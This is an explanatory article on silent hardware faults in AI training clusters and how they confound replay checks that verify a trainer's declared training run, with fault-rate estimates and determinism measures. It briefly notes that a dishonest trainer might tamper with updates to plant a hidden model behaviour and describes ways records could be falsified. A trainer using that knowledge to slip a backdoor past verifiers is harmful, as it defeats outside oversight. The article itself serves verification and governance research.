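# Silent hardware faults and the verification of AI training by replay: telling a faulty chip from a dishonest trainer

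## How replay checks work and how a silent fault breaks them

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that computer hardware returns without signaling an error. The program then continues running with the incorrect value. Large AI models train on thousands of processors for weeks or months, and at that scale silent faults occur repeatedly, even in honest training runs.

These faults complicate any attempt by outsiders to check how a company trained a model. In one proposed method, replay, the party that trains the model (the trainer) keeps a detailed record of the run, and a second party (the verifier) recomputes parts of the run and compares the results with the record. The verifier might be a client who paid for the training, or a government that restricts what kinds of model companies may train. When a recomputed result differs from the recorded one, the trainer may have given a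 false account of the run, or a chip may have miscalculated without anyone noticing.

### Training steps, checkpoints and hashes

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts. Training proceeds in steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples from the training data, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a single number for how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the simplest version of this as

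Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇Lᵢ₋₁

where Wᵢ is the full set of weights after step i, ∇L is the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind, so an error at one step carries over into the steps after it.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state from which the run can continue, so it must hold more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). Its checkpoints also hold the running averages of past gradients that the update rule uses, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the training data. If any of these is missing, a replay can diverge from the original run even though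 the saved weights look plausible. The basic unit of a replay is the interval, which is the stretch of training between two checkpoints.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, computed with a public function. If a single bit of the data changes, the hash changes, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. A checkpoint may take up terabytes, but its hash is only a few dozen bytes long. The trainer can therefore hand over the hash today and the checkpoint months later, and the verifier can confirm that the checkpoint hasn't changed.

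### The stages of a replay check

Jia and colleagues designed their scheme for owners who need to prove that they trained a disputed model, and for owners who outsource training to workers they do not trust. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with hashes of the data batches. The verifier loads a saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the next saved set. To save work, it replays only the intervals with the largest weight changes, where Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to be easiest to detect. They mention both hardware failure and malice as reasons a worker might return corrupted results, but their verification procedure returns only success or failure.

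Shavit (2023) brought the idea to AI governance in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to check whether large training runs comply with rules. Chips would log hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the trainer would later have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. The verifier would rerun selected segments of the training on a cluster that both sides trust, to keep the trainer's data and models confidential.

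Xia and colleagues describe a current and fairly complete version of the procedure. Before training starts, the client and the trainer fix the specification (base model, settings and dataset) and publish hashes of it. During training, the trainer produces a hashed record for every step, covering the state before and after the step, the data batch, the loss, the size of the weight update and the learning rate. Each record contains the hash of the previous record, which fixes their order. The trainer saves a full checkpoint every few steps.

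After the last step, the trainer seals the record by giving the verifier a summary hash that depends on every step, and the verifier acknowledges receipt. Any later edit to the record would change the hash. No one learns which steps the verifier will check until after this exchange, because a trainer who knew beforehand could compute those steps honestly and fake the rest. The full design selects the steps using a random seed from a public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular times, while the working prototype generates its randomness locally.

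The system ranks all steps by their change in loss and the size of their weight update, and draws most of its checks from the top of the ranking. A silent fault large enough to make the loss jump moves its step up the ranking, so the verifier is more likely to check an honest trainer's faulty step than an ordinary one.

For each step drawn, the trainer supplies the nearest earlier checkpoint and the data batches. The verifier confirms that their hashes match the sealed record, restores the state, reruns the training from there and compares its results with the record at every step.

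Xia and colleagues tried this on a model with seven billion weights, which they fine-tuned for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier accepted the first seven of ten randomly drawn steps, then rejected step 35, where the record gave an update size of zero and the recomputation gave about 0.085. By then it had replayed 34 steps. Separate checks aimed at the other two falsehoods caught both, and an honest control passed. A pass shows only that the checked intervals agree with the sealed record, so the unchecked ones could still contain errors or false entries.

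### What makes a fault silent

Most software is written on the assumption that a processor either works or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) calls this the "fail-stop" assumption and describes processor cores that violate it, for which the only symptom of failure is a wrong answer. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026), a study of defective chips in the training clusters of the Chinese company ByteDance, distinguishes silent corruption from crashes, in which the program ends abnormally, and from detected unrecoverable errors, in which the hardware or software detects the problem and stops the program before the damage spreads. Engineers can act on a crash or a detected error at once, but a silent fault gives no sign when it happens. It may cause a crash later, as in one ByteDance case where a chip corrupted an intermediate table and the program failed a few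 lines further on, in code that was correct.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault in Facebook's data centres that caused database files to go missing. The fault was in one core of one processor, and the machine's error logs recorded no errors. When the core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53, it always returned 0 instead of 156, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. The software used this function to compute file sizes, so it treated some files that contained data as empty and skipped them.

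Servers use error-correcting memory to protect against corrupted data. The memory stores extra check bits with each value and, when it reads the value back, tests whether the two still match. This works because the value read should equal the value written. An arithmetic unit produces a new value, so there is no earlier copy to compare it with. If the unit computes 2 × 3 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with check bits that match 5 and detects no error when it reads the value back. Catching the error requires repeating the calculation or testing it against a checksum. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that redundant execution can make logic more reliable but often adds significant overhead. The computer science department at the University of Cambridge likewise says that such protection is rare outside memory because logic is difficult to protect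 without much overhead.

At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between memory error counts and silent faults, and nothing abnormal in the defective chips' clock speeds or temperatures. Hardware logs that show no problems are therefore poor evidence that a trainer's chips computed correctly.

Silent faults may be transient or persistent. A transient fault is a one-off error on a healthy chip, for example when a cosmic ray flips a bit. A persistent fault comes from a defect in the chip itself, due to manufacture or wear, and produces wrong results repeatedly. Meta (2025) attributes silent errors in its fleet largely to silicon defects and reports that they are now far more common than errors from cosmic rays. A persistent fault may still show up only rarely. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the same work on defective chips, some chips went wrong every time and others as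 rarely as once in a hundred million attempts. A verifier can test the defective chip after a persistent fault, but a transient fault leaves no defect to find.

### How a fault appears in the comparison

Whether a replay reveals a silent fault depends on how the verifier compares results. The stricter rule, bit-exact comparison, requires the replayed state to equal the recorded state in every bit. Training must therefore be deterministic, meaning that healthy hardware gives identical bits each time. Xia and colleagues use this rule, with the verifier running the same software on the same type of chip as the trainer. In their tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

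Under bit-exact comparison, any wrong bit that survives into the recorded state causes a mismatch, however little it matters to the model. Some errors disappear before then. Many networks contain a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so if a chip turns −3 into −5 just before that function, the result is zero either way. Rounding can also absorb small errors. When an error does survive, comparing hashes shows that the two states differ, but the verifier needs the numbers themselves to tell where and by how much.

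Under the looser rule, the verifier accepts an interval if the distance between the replayed and recorded weights is at most some threshold δ. Jia and colleagues used this rule because they wanted verification to succeed even on different hardware, where rounding alone makes results drift apart. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the verifier must choose a δ larger than the error that honest reproduction introduces but far smaller than the distance between the final weights of two complete runs that differ only in their random elements.

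A small fault passes this test. One rule of thumb from Jia and colleagues sets δ to the average of a few weight updates, so a fault would have to displace the weights by roughly a whole training step before the verifier rejected anything. Many real faults are much smaller. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent faults, and compared each with a healthy machine. The largest gradient error at any step was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient, and on 12 of the 15 machines the error stayed below 2%. With the simple update formula above, a 5.1% error displaces the weights by about a twentieth of one update. This is only a rough guide, because the update rules of large runs rescale the gradient. Most single errors of this kind would still pass, though errors from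 many steps could add up within an interval.

Large faults cause the replay check to fail under either rule, and they do occur. In the same experiments, some values inside the network were wrong by factors of more than a trillion, and a few machines produced sudden jumps in the loss during fine-tuning. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports a similar range, from corruption that resembles harmless numerical noise to corruption that derails training.

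A tolerance spares the honest trainer some false alarms, but it also lets small dishonest changes pass. Xia and colleagues reject it because a dishonest trainer could stay within the threshold in each interval and still build up a substantial change over many intervals. Their rule requires a bit-exact match, which prevents this but also makes every surviving fault look like a violation.

### Why one fault spoils one interval

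A single wrong number early in a run does not make every later replay check fail, because the verifier starts each replay from the recorded checkpoint, whatever that checkpoint contains. Xia and colleagues point out that each later step may be a correct computation from a corrupted starting state, and in that case it is still valid.

In this example, a run has five intervals with checkpoints C0 to C5, and a chip makes one error during the third interval. An asterisk marks states that differ from those of a fault-free run.

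| Interval | Recorded start | Recorded end | Result of replay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C0 | C1 | C1 | match |
| 2 | C1 | C2 | C2 | match |
| 3 | C2 | C3* | C3 | mismatch |
| 4 | C3* | C4* | C4* | match |
| 5 | C4* | C5* | C5* | match |

If the verifier had rerun the whole training from C0, it would have found that C3, C4 and C5 all differed from the record. When it checks each interval separately, only the third fails. The final model differs from the one that fault-free hardware would have produced, but the record is correct about how the trainer got from C3* to C5*. This argument depends on each interval starting from exactly the checkpoint that ended the previous one, which the verifier can confirm by comparing hashes.

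The number of failed intervals therefore depends on how often something went wrong, not how early. One transient fault spoils one interval, while a chip with a persistent fault may spoil several, scattered over the time it was in use. A trainer who skips a single update and then trains honestly also spoils just one interval.

The range of checks that fail is slightly different in a system that checks individual steps. Suppose ReplayAudit saves a checkpoint every five steps and a fault occurs at step 13. A check of step 11 or 12 ends before the fault and passes. A check of step 13, 14 or 15 starts from the checkpoint at step 10, replays the faulty step and fails. A check of step 16 also fails, because the verifier has to replay the previous interval to confirm the change in loss since step 15. Every check from step 17 onwards passes.

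### Possible causes of a mismatch

A mismatch has four possible causes. One is a difference in software. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and two healthy machines may disagree for this reason alone. Ma and colleagues removed this cause in advance by fixing the order of all operations. Their 15 healthy machines then gave identical results, so the team could attribute any remaining difference to a fault.

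A fault in the verifier's own hardware can also make the replay wrong when the record is correct. Xia and colleagues partly allow for this by treating the outcome as "inconclusive", and not counting it against the trainer, if the verifier's execution fails. This covers only failures the verifier can detect. If its hardware has a silent fault, the replay runs to the end, and the verifier finds a difference and rejects an honest record.

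A silent fault on the trainer's side leads to the same rejection. The trainer followed the declared procedure and recorded what its chips produced, but one chip produced a wrong value.

The remaining cause is a false declaration. The trainer may have skipped steps, used smaller batches, changed the learning rate, added undeclared data or tampered with the updates to plant a hidden behaviour. In the test by Xia and colleagues, the false value at step 35 was zero, while the recomputation gave 0.085. The defective core that Dixit and colleagues found also returned zero when the right answer was 156. A verifier with only the record and the replay would see much the same thing in both cases.

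## Estimating how many silent faults an honest run contains

A verifier needs to know how many silent faults to expect in an honest run, because an unexplained mismatch is stronger evidence of dishonesty if honest hardware would have produced none in a run of that size than if it would have produced ten. Several companies have published counts of defective processors or of faults in particular training runs. A verifier can estimate a rough rate from these counts, although each company counted something slightly different.

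Studies of general-purpose processors give the share of chips that are defective, while reports from training clusters give the number of incidents in a run. The share of defective chips does not directly determine the number of incidents, because defective chips differ widely in how often they err.

### Defective chips in processor fleets

The first reports concerned central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Facebook's 2021 paper on the missing database files described a single faulty core in detail. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) then gave a rate for the fleet of Facebook, by then renamed Meta, of about one device in a thousand after roughly three years of testing. Earlier studies of transient faults had assumed about one per million devices, a thousandth of that rate. Meta repeated its figure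 in 2025 in connection with accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do most of the computation in AI training.

Meta got its count by testing. One program, Fleetscanner, runs calculations with known answers for some minutes while a machine is out of service for maintenance, then checks the results. Another, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds alongside a machine's normal work. According to Meta (2022), Ripple catches 70% of the faults within 15 days, whereas Fleetscanner may take about six months to catch the same ones, but only Fleetscanner can find the other 30%. With Ripple alone, Meta would have counted 30% fewer bad chips.

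*Cores that don't count* gives a vaguer figure for Google, a few bad cores per several thousand machines. A core is one of the independent processing units on a chip, and a server has many, so this is not quite the same measure as Meta's faulty devices. Google's engineers noticed these cores because of the disruption they caused across a large fleet. The paper calls them "mercurial" because their errors come and go and a small change in the code can make a core much more or much less reliable.

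The most exact count comes from Alibaba. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of more than a million CPUs in 28 data centres over 32 months. The tests used 633 programs from the chip manufacturer, some of which repeat one instruction in a loop while others imitate real cloud workloads. The manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor counted. The rate was 3.61 per 10,000, or about one in 2,800, roughly a third of Meta's rate.

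Alibaba tested its processors at four points, and the yield of each was very uneven:

| When Alibaba tested | Faulty CPUs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data centre | 0.18 |
| After installing the system, before the machine entered service | 2.306 |
| In regular tests during service | 0.348 |

More than 90% of the faulty processors never reached production. But nearly two thirds of them were found only in the third round of testing, so a chip that has passed one or two tests may still be defective. Only about one processor in 29,000 failed during service, and some of these had already passed several rounds of regular tests. Silent faults still affected Alibaba's cloud services, partly because testing the whole fleet takes months and a fault can cause damage between tests.

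The rate also ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine processor designs, and newer designs were no better than older ones. A verifier who applies one design's rate to another could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

Meta's figure implies about ten defective chips in a cluster of 10,000, and Alibaba's implies three or four. The expected number falls to about a third of one chip if we count only the faults that Alibaba found after screening. None of these numbers measures how often the defective chips would spoil a calculation during a training run.

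### Incidents in training runs

Training is harder on chips than most server work. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in language-model training, notes that heavy training loads can bring out latent defects that the manufacturer's stress tests would probably miss. Counts of silent faults from training runs are therefore better evidence for this estimate than counts from CPU fleets, though there are fewer of them.

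Google's Gemini Team gave an early estimate in *Gemini* (2023), its paper on the first Gemini models. Given the scale of the training, the team expected silent faults to affect the run "every week or two". Google trained the largest model on its own AI chips, called TPUs, which it installs in groups of 4,096 and combined across several data centres. The paper does not report how many faults actually occurred or the total number of chips.

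*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. The job was interrupted 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly. Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. The paper lists silent corruption as a suspected rather than confirmed hardware problem, so even these six are uncertain.

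Meta later published a similar breakdown for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts 37 of 678 unexpected interruptions (5.5%) in a class called "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption". The class also includes other numerical errors that software can cause, such as NaN results ("not a number", the value a computer returns for operations like zero divided by zero). But the engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven of about 4,000 servers. A software error would be very unlikely to keep recurring on the same seven, so bad hardware probably caused most of the interruptions.

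These two Meta counts include only faults that interrupted the job. ByteDance also looked for faults that let training continue. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that detects faults by checking selected calculations during training. Over 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), Aegis identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Three led to a visible failure, such as a NaN loss, while training continued in the other 15.

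Google's second report, *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), counts corrupted training steps and covers a run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each. In earlier large runs, Google's engineers could take many hours to find a machine with a silent fault. Training stopped while they searched, and they then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps.

For the newer models, the engineers used a method they call split-phase detection. A central program monitors the training metrics and flags any step where they look suspicious. The system immediately repeats that step and compares checksums (short numerical summaries) of each chip's intermediate results. The replay is deterministic, so a difference shows where the corruption began. Replay takes more computation than monitoring, so the system replays only flagged steps. With this method, the engineers found chips with intermittent faults within a few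 minutes and removed them from the job.

During the run, the system replayed about 0.25% of all steps. Hardware corruption accounted for 6% of these replays. In the other 94%, the metrics had looked odd although the hardware had computed correctly, so odd training metrics alone are weak evidence of a fault. The method can also miss faults, because it doesn't replay corrupted steps whose metrics look normal, and the checksums agree if the same chip makes exactly the same mistake in the replay.

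### Converting the counts to rates

Dividing the computing time by the number of incidents puts most of these reports on a common scale. For ByteDance the division is simple:

35,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 18 incidents ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident

For Llama 3, the computing time follows from the size of the cluster and the length of the period:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours

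21.2 million ÷ 6 interruptions ≈ 3.5 million GPU-hours per interruption

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day but do not give the length of their job. At that rate, 678 interruptions correspond to about 295,000 server-days. If each server has eight GPUs, that is roughly 57 million GPU-hours, or about 74 days on 32,000 GPUs. Dividing the GPU-hours by 37 gives one interruption per 1.5 million.

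As an example, take a run on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days:

10,000 GPUs × 90 days × 24 hours = 21.6 million GPU-hours

21.6 million ÷ 1.9 million ≈ 11 incidents

The other two rates give 6 and 14 for the same run.

| Source | What it counted | Computing time (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours per incident | Expected in the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 18 incidents | 35 million | 1.9 million | 11 |
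| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 6 interruptions | 21.2 million | 3.5 million | 6 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 37 interruptions | about 57 million | 1.5 million | 14 |

These counts are small, so chance alone makes the rates uncertain. If incidents occur independently, the 18 at ByteDance are compatible with a true average of about 11 to 28 over the same computing time (a 95% confidence interval). For the example run, that means between 7 and 18 incidents. The same calculation for the six Llama 3 interruptions gives between 2 and 13. The ranges overlap a good deal, so the two companies' hardware may have been equally reliable. The real uncertainty is wider because the incidents were not independent, as some of the 13 GPUs at ByteDance failed more than once.

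The two Gemini reports are harder to convert to a rate per chip-hour. The first omits the number of chips. If Google had used only two groups of 4,096 TPUs, one event every week or two would mean one per 1.4 to 2.8 million chip-hours, which is close to the other rates. If it used more chips, the rate per chip would be lower.

For Gemini 2.5, multiplying the two published shares gives the proportion of steps with known corruption:

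0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015, or about one step in 6,700

A run of 100,000 steps would then contain 15 corrupted steps. Comparing this with the other rates also requires knowing how long Google's steps took. Salpekar and colleagues report about 20 seconds for a normal step in their very large jobs. If Google's steps took equally long, one would have been corrupted about every 37 hours, several times as often as the first Gemini report suggests. Part of the gap may come from counting steps instead of events, since a bad chip can corrupt several steps in the few minutes before the system removes it.

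The expected number of incidents grows with the size of the run. At ByteDance's rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days would have about 111 incidents, or more than one a day. Fine-tuning a model on eight GPUs for one day takes only 192 GPU-hours, so the chance of an incident is about one in 10,000. That chance is an average over good and bad chips, and it is much higher if one of the eight is defective.

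Scaling the fault rate in proportion to cluster size may understate the number of silent faults in the largest runs. On 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues saw 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, but their production data show a failure every 18 minutes. They do not say whether silent faults also became more frequent.

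### Why the rates are hard to compare

Detection methods account for much of the difference between the counts. At ByteDance, only one incident in six was visible without Aegis. If Meta's engineers also noticed only one silent fault in six during the Llama 3 run, the true number would have been 36 instead of 6. That would be one per 590,000 GPU-hours, or 37 in the example run. This is a guess, since Meta may have found some of its six by other means, but a count of interruptions could be several times too low.

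Aegis can also miss faults. To save computing time, ByteDance ran some of Aegis's checks on only a sample of the calculations, and a few types of operation had no check. Lei and colleagues looked for missed faults by periodically repeating whole training tasks and by investigating unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose fault was in a part of the network that Aegis did not cover. They cannot completely rule out others.

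The companies also differed in what they counted as an incident. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had a slightly higher rate of interruptions than ByteDance's clusters but a lower rate of faulty hardware, with one bad server per 8 million GPU-hours compared with ByteDance's one bad GPU per 2.7 million. Meta's few bad servers each stopped the job about five times on average, whereas most of ByteDance's bad GPUs appear in the count only once.

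Even within one company, it can be hard to decide which GPUs count as defective. Aegis also issues a weaker kind of alert, a warning, when one GPU's results lie far outside the range of the others. There were 21 warnings during the deployment. Eleven came from GPUs that engineers later showed to be faulty. Six came from a single GPU over one month, but the offline diagnostic tools found no fault in it, so whether to count it as defective is a matter of judgement. Three came from different GPUs during the first phase of training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms.

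In a second ByteDance paper, Zheng and colleagues describe a diagnosis system that has identified 40 defective GPUs. Engineers start the system when a job crashes or its loss behaves strangely, so a GPU that corrupts results without such symptoms would not trigger a search. The paper doesn't give the total GPU-hours, so we can't calculate a fault rate from it either.

Screening removes some bad chips before anyone counts them. ByteDance puts all its GPUs through strict stress tests before training, so its 13 faulty GPUs had all passed them. When Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known silent faults, the tests detected only two. The remaining faults were hard to find because screening had already removed the easy ones. A trainer who rents GPUs from a provider with laxer tests should expect more incidents than the published rates suggest.

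Finally, the hardware differs. Meta trained Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and Google trained the Gemini models on several generations of TPUs. No published study compares the silent-fault rates of AI chips as Wang and colleagues compared those of CPU designs. If AI chips vary as much as those CPUs did, the choice of chip could matter more than all the other differences combined.

ByteDance's rate is the best of these figures for a first estimate. It comes from a search for faults that did not stop the job, it is based on a known amount of computing time, and Lei and colleagues report an incident only after a second check confirms it. The estimate of 11 for the example run could still easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

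### How the rate changes with age

A single rate also hides changes over time. Zheng and colleagues recorded when each confirmed case in ByteDance's clusters first appeared:

| When the first silent fault appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| During burn-in, the stress test before deployment | 25% |
| Within the first two months of service | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

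Three quarters of the faults therefore appeared after the GPUs had entered service. At Alibaba, by contrast, more than 90% of faulty CPUs failed before production.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the chips wear out. According to the vendor's analysis, long periods of intensive computation put electrical stress on the circuits and gradually change their resistance, until some calculations come out wrong. Once a GPU starts producing silent errors, its error rate usually rises.

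Some of the chips that failed after a year may instead have been defective from the start, since in ByteDance's experience stress tests miss most defective GPUs. An experiment by Dixit and colleagues gives cleaner evidence that chips do wear out. They ran the same sequence of calculations on one device once a day, and it gave correct results for six months and then failed. Because they tested only one device, the experiment cannot show how many of the late cases at ByteDance were due to wear.

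The number of faults a verifier should expect depends partly on how long the GPUs have been in use. If faults are spread evenly within each period in the table, a 90-day run on GPUs fresh from burn-in would cover the period when 27.5% of all first faults appear, which is the 25% from the first two months plus a quarter of the next 10%. The same run started two months later would cover only 7.5%. A run around the first anniversary of deployment could again see many more. The ByteDance data end about one year after deployment, so they don't show what happens in older clusters.

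Removing faulty chips lowers the expected number of silent faults. Of the 18 incidents in the Aegis deployment, 13 occurred in the first half and 5 in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs as Aegis found them. If each half covered about 17.5 million GPU-hours, the rate fell from one incident per 1.3 million GPU-hours to one per 3.5 million. The example run would have 16 incidents at the earlier rate and 6 at the later one.

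The explanation is plausible because every incident recurred on the same GPU, and a GPU removed from the cluster cannot fail there again. The numbers alone are weaker evidence, since a constant rate would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 by chance about one time in ten. Still, a verifier has reason to ask how long the trainer had used the cluster and whether anyone had been removing bad chips from it.

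### Faults that stay in the record

The published counts cover only faults that somebody caught. The number of faults that stay in the training record and cause mismatches on replay can be much smaller or much larger.

Fewer silent faults cause mismatches when the trainer detects faults and repairs the damage. After Aegis confirms an incident, the training job can resume from an earlier checkpoint without the faulty GPU, so the corrupted steps do not contribute to the final model. If the trainer always does this, only the faults that the system missed cause mismatches. ByteDance knows of one GPU with a missed fault in 35 million GPU-hours, which corresponds to 0.6 such GPUs in the example run. The true number could be higher, since others may be undiscovered.

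Without such a system, the trainer in the example would notice about two of the 11 incidents and leave nine in the record, going by the proportions at ByteDance. The figure of 11 may also be too low, because it comes from clusters where engineers took bad GPUs out of service, and a bad GPU that nobody notices keeps computing. Lei and colleagues found that the time between repeated incidents on the same GPU ranged from seconds to days. A GPU that starts to fail on day 30 of the run and then makes one error a day could spoil 60 intervals by the end, and the cluster may contain several such GPUs.

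## Preparing a run so that software differences do not look like faults

At ByteDance's rate, a 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs contains about eleven silent faults. A verifier who compares results bit for bit can find them only if the rest of the replay matches the record. If healthy chips return slightly different bits each time they run the same program, nearly every interval ends in a mismatch, and the verifier cannot pick out the few that contain a fault. A tolerance wide enough to ignore these harmless differences would also hide most faults. The trainer therefore has to remove the software differences before the run starts, because a verifier cannot reconstruct an order of operations that nobody fixed or recorded.

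### Why the order of addition changes the result

Training software stores most numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits. After each operation, the chip rounds the result to a number that the format can hold, so the order of the operations matters. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with three numbers:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

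In the 32-bit format of this example, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. Adding a millionth to 100 million therefore gives 100 million again, and subtracting 100 million then gives zero. If the subtraction comes first, the result is a millionth.

GPUs make the order of addition hard to control because they compute many parts of a long sum at the same time. Qiang and colleagues describe how this happens in attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. During the gradient calculation, hundreds of the GPU's processing units each compute a contribution to the same total and add it as soon as they finish. Small timing differences change the order, so two runs on the same healthy GPU can differ in their last bits and then drift apart.

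### The differences that ByteDance measured

Zheng and colleagues needed exact replay to find ByteDance's defective GPUs, and they measured three obstacles to it. One was that certain kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, can give different outputs for the same inputs. Scatter-add, for instance, adds a list of values into chosen positions of an array, and when several values go to the same position, the order in which they are added can vary. Over repeated runs on the same inputs, its outputs varied by up to about 0.003 either side of their mean. When the order was fixed, the outputs were identical to the bit every time, so faulty hardware had not caused the variation.

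The network between the GPUs had a similar effect. At each step, the GPUs add up the gradients they computed from different shares of the data. A communication library plans this sum according to the state of the network, for example by passing partial sums around a ring or combining them in a tree. If a network card fails or a link slows down, the library may change the plan mid-run, which changes the order of the additions. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on five network layouts and found that the losses differed by several thousandths within 100 steps.

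Changing the size of the cluster can also change the results, because training software divides the work differently at different scales and may use different kernels. This matters because engineers and verifiers would both rather replay on a smaller cluster than occupy 10,000 GPUs to check one of them. Zheng and colleagues compared a run on 64 healthy GPUs with one on 64 GPUs that included faulty hardware and one on 128 healthy GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs shifted the loss more than the faulty hardware did.

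A verifier who replays at a smaller scale and compares loss curves could therefore blame a chip for a difference caused by a change in the software, or miss a bad chip because the change of scale seems to explain the whole difference. The experiment covers only one configuration at two sizes, so the proportions will vary, but loss curves from a smaller replay are poor evidence for or against a hardware fault.

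### The settings that ByteDance fixed

Deterministic training still involves random choices. The software shuffles the data, for example, and may switch off random parts of the network at each step. Zheng and colleagues require only that a replay from the same checkpoint produces the same random sequence again. They dealt with the other differences as follows:

| Source of variation | What ByteDance did |
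|---|---|
| Kernels without a fixed order | Switched on every deterministic option in the training software, turned off the automatic choice of the fastest kernel, made competing additions take turns, and rewrote some kernels |
| State of the network | Locked the method of summing and the number of parallel channels, and recorded the order of messages |
| Size of the cluster | Changed only the number of data-parallel groups (sets of chips that each hold one copy of the model) and kept the division of work within each group |

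ByteDance uses the kernel and network settings throughout its production training, because a replay can reproduce a run only if both use the same settings. Step times stayed within 0.01% of those of ordinary training, and debugging took 30% as long as before.

Other measurements of the slowdown are much higher. Xia and colleagues found that deterministic kernels lengthened each training step by 13% to 77%, with larger slowdowns for longer training texts. Qiang and colleagues report that a fixed order of addition slows the gradient calculation in a widely used attention program by up to 37.9%. They recovered part of the lost speed by rescheduling the work so that the processing units wait less for each other, which made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. Attention takes up a growing share of the work as texts get longer, which may explain why Xia and colleagues found larger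 slowdowns with longer texts.

Engineering effort probably explains the gap between 0.01% and 77%. ByteDance rewrote kernels for its own models, while Xia and colleagues used the deterministic settings of standard software. Overhead is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to leave its training nondeterministic, but a better one for a small firm that fine-tunes models with standard tools.

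The Chinese company DeepSeek has done the same at a very large scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights, each trained on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek's engineers wrote deterministic kernels for the whole process and report "minimal performance overhead". In the attention gradient, each processing unit adds its contributions into a separate buffer, and a final pass sums the buffers in a fixed order. The company's stated reasons include debugging hardware and software, and it does not mention outside verifiers. Google's replay of suspicious steps during the Gemini 2.5 run also relied on determinism. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. A trainer who prepares for replay checks would mostly be doing what large developers already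 do for their own benefit.

DeepSeek's kernels also produce the same bits for a token wherever it appears in a batch. This helps a verifier whose smaller cluster must group the examples differently, though the gradients must still be added in the same order. Splitting one copy of the model over a different number of chips also changes the bits. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that remove this difference when developers run trained models or train them by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

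### Checking that healthy hardware really agrees

A trainer may wrongly believe that a run is deterministic, so the verifier needs evidence that it is. The simplest test is to repeat some steps on several healthy machines and compare the results bit for bit. In a test of this kind, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps and found no differences.

A run of 2,100 matching steps does not rule out rare software differences. If such differences occur independently, the true rate could still be as high as one mismatch in 700 steps (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). It would take about 20,000 matching steps to rule out, with the same confidence, software mismatches as common as the known hardware corruption in the Gemini 2.5 run, which affected about one step in 6,700.

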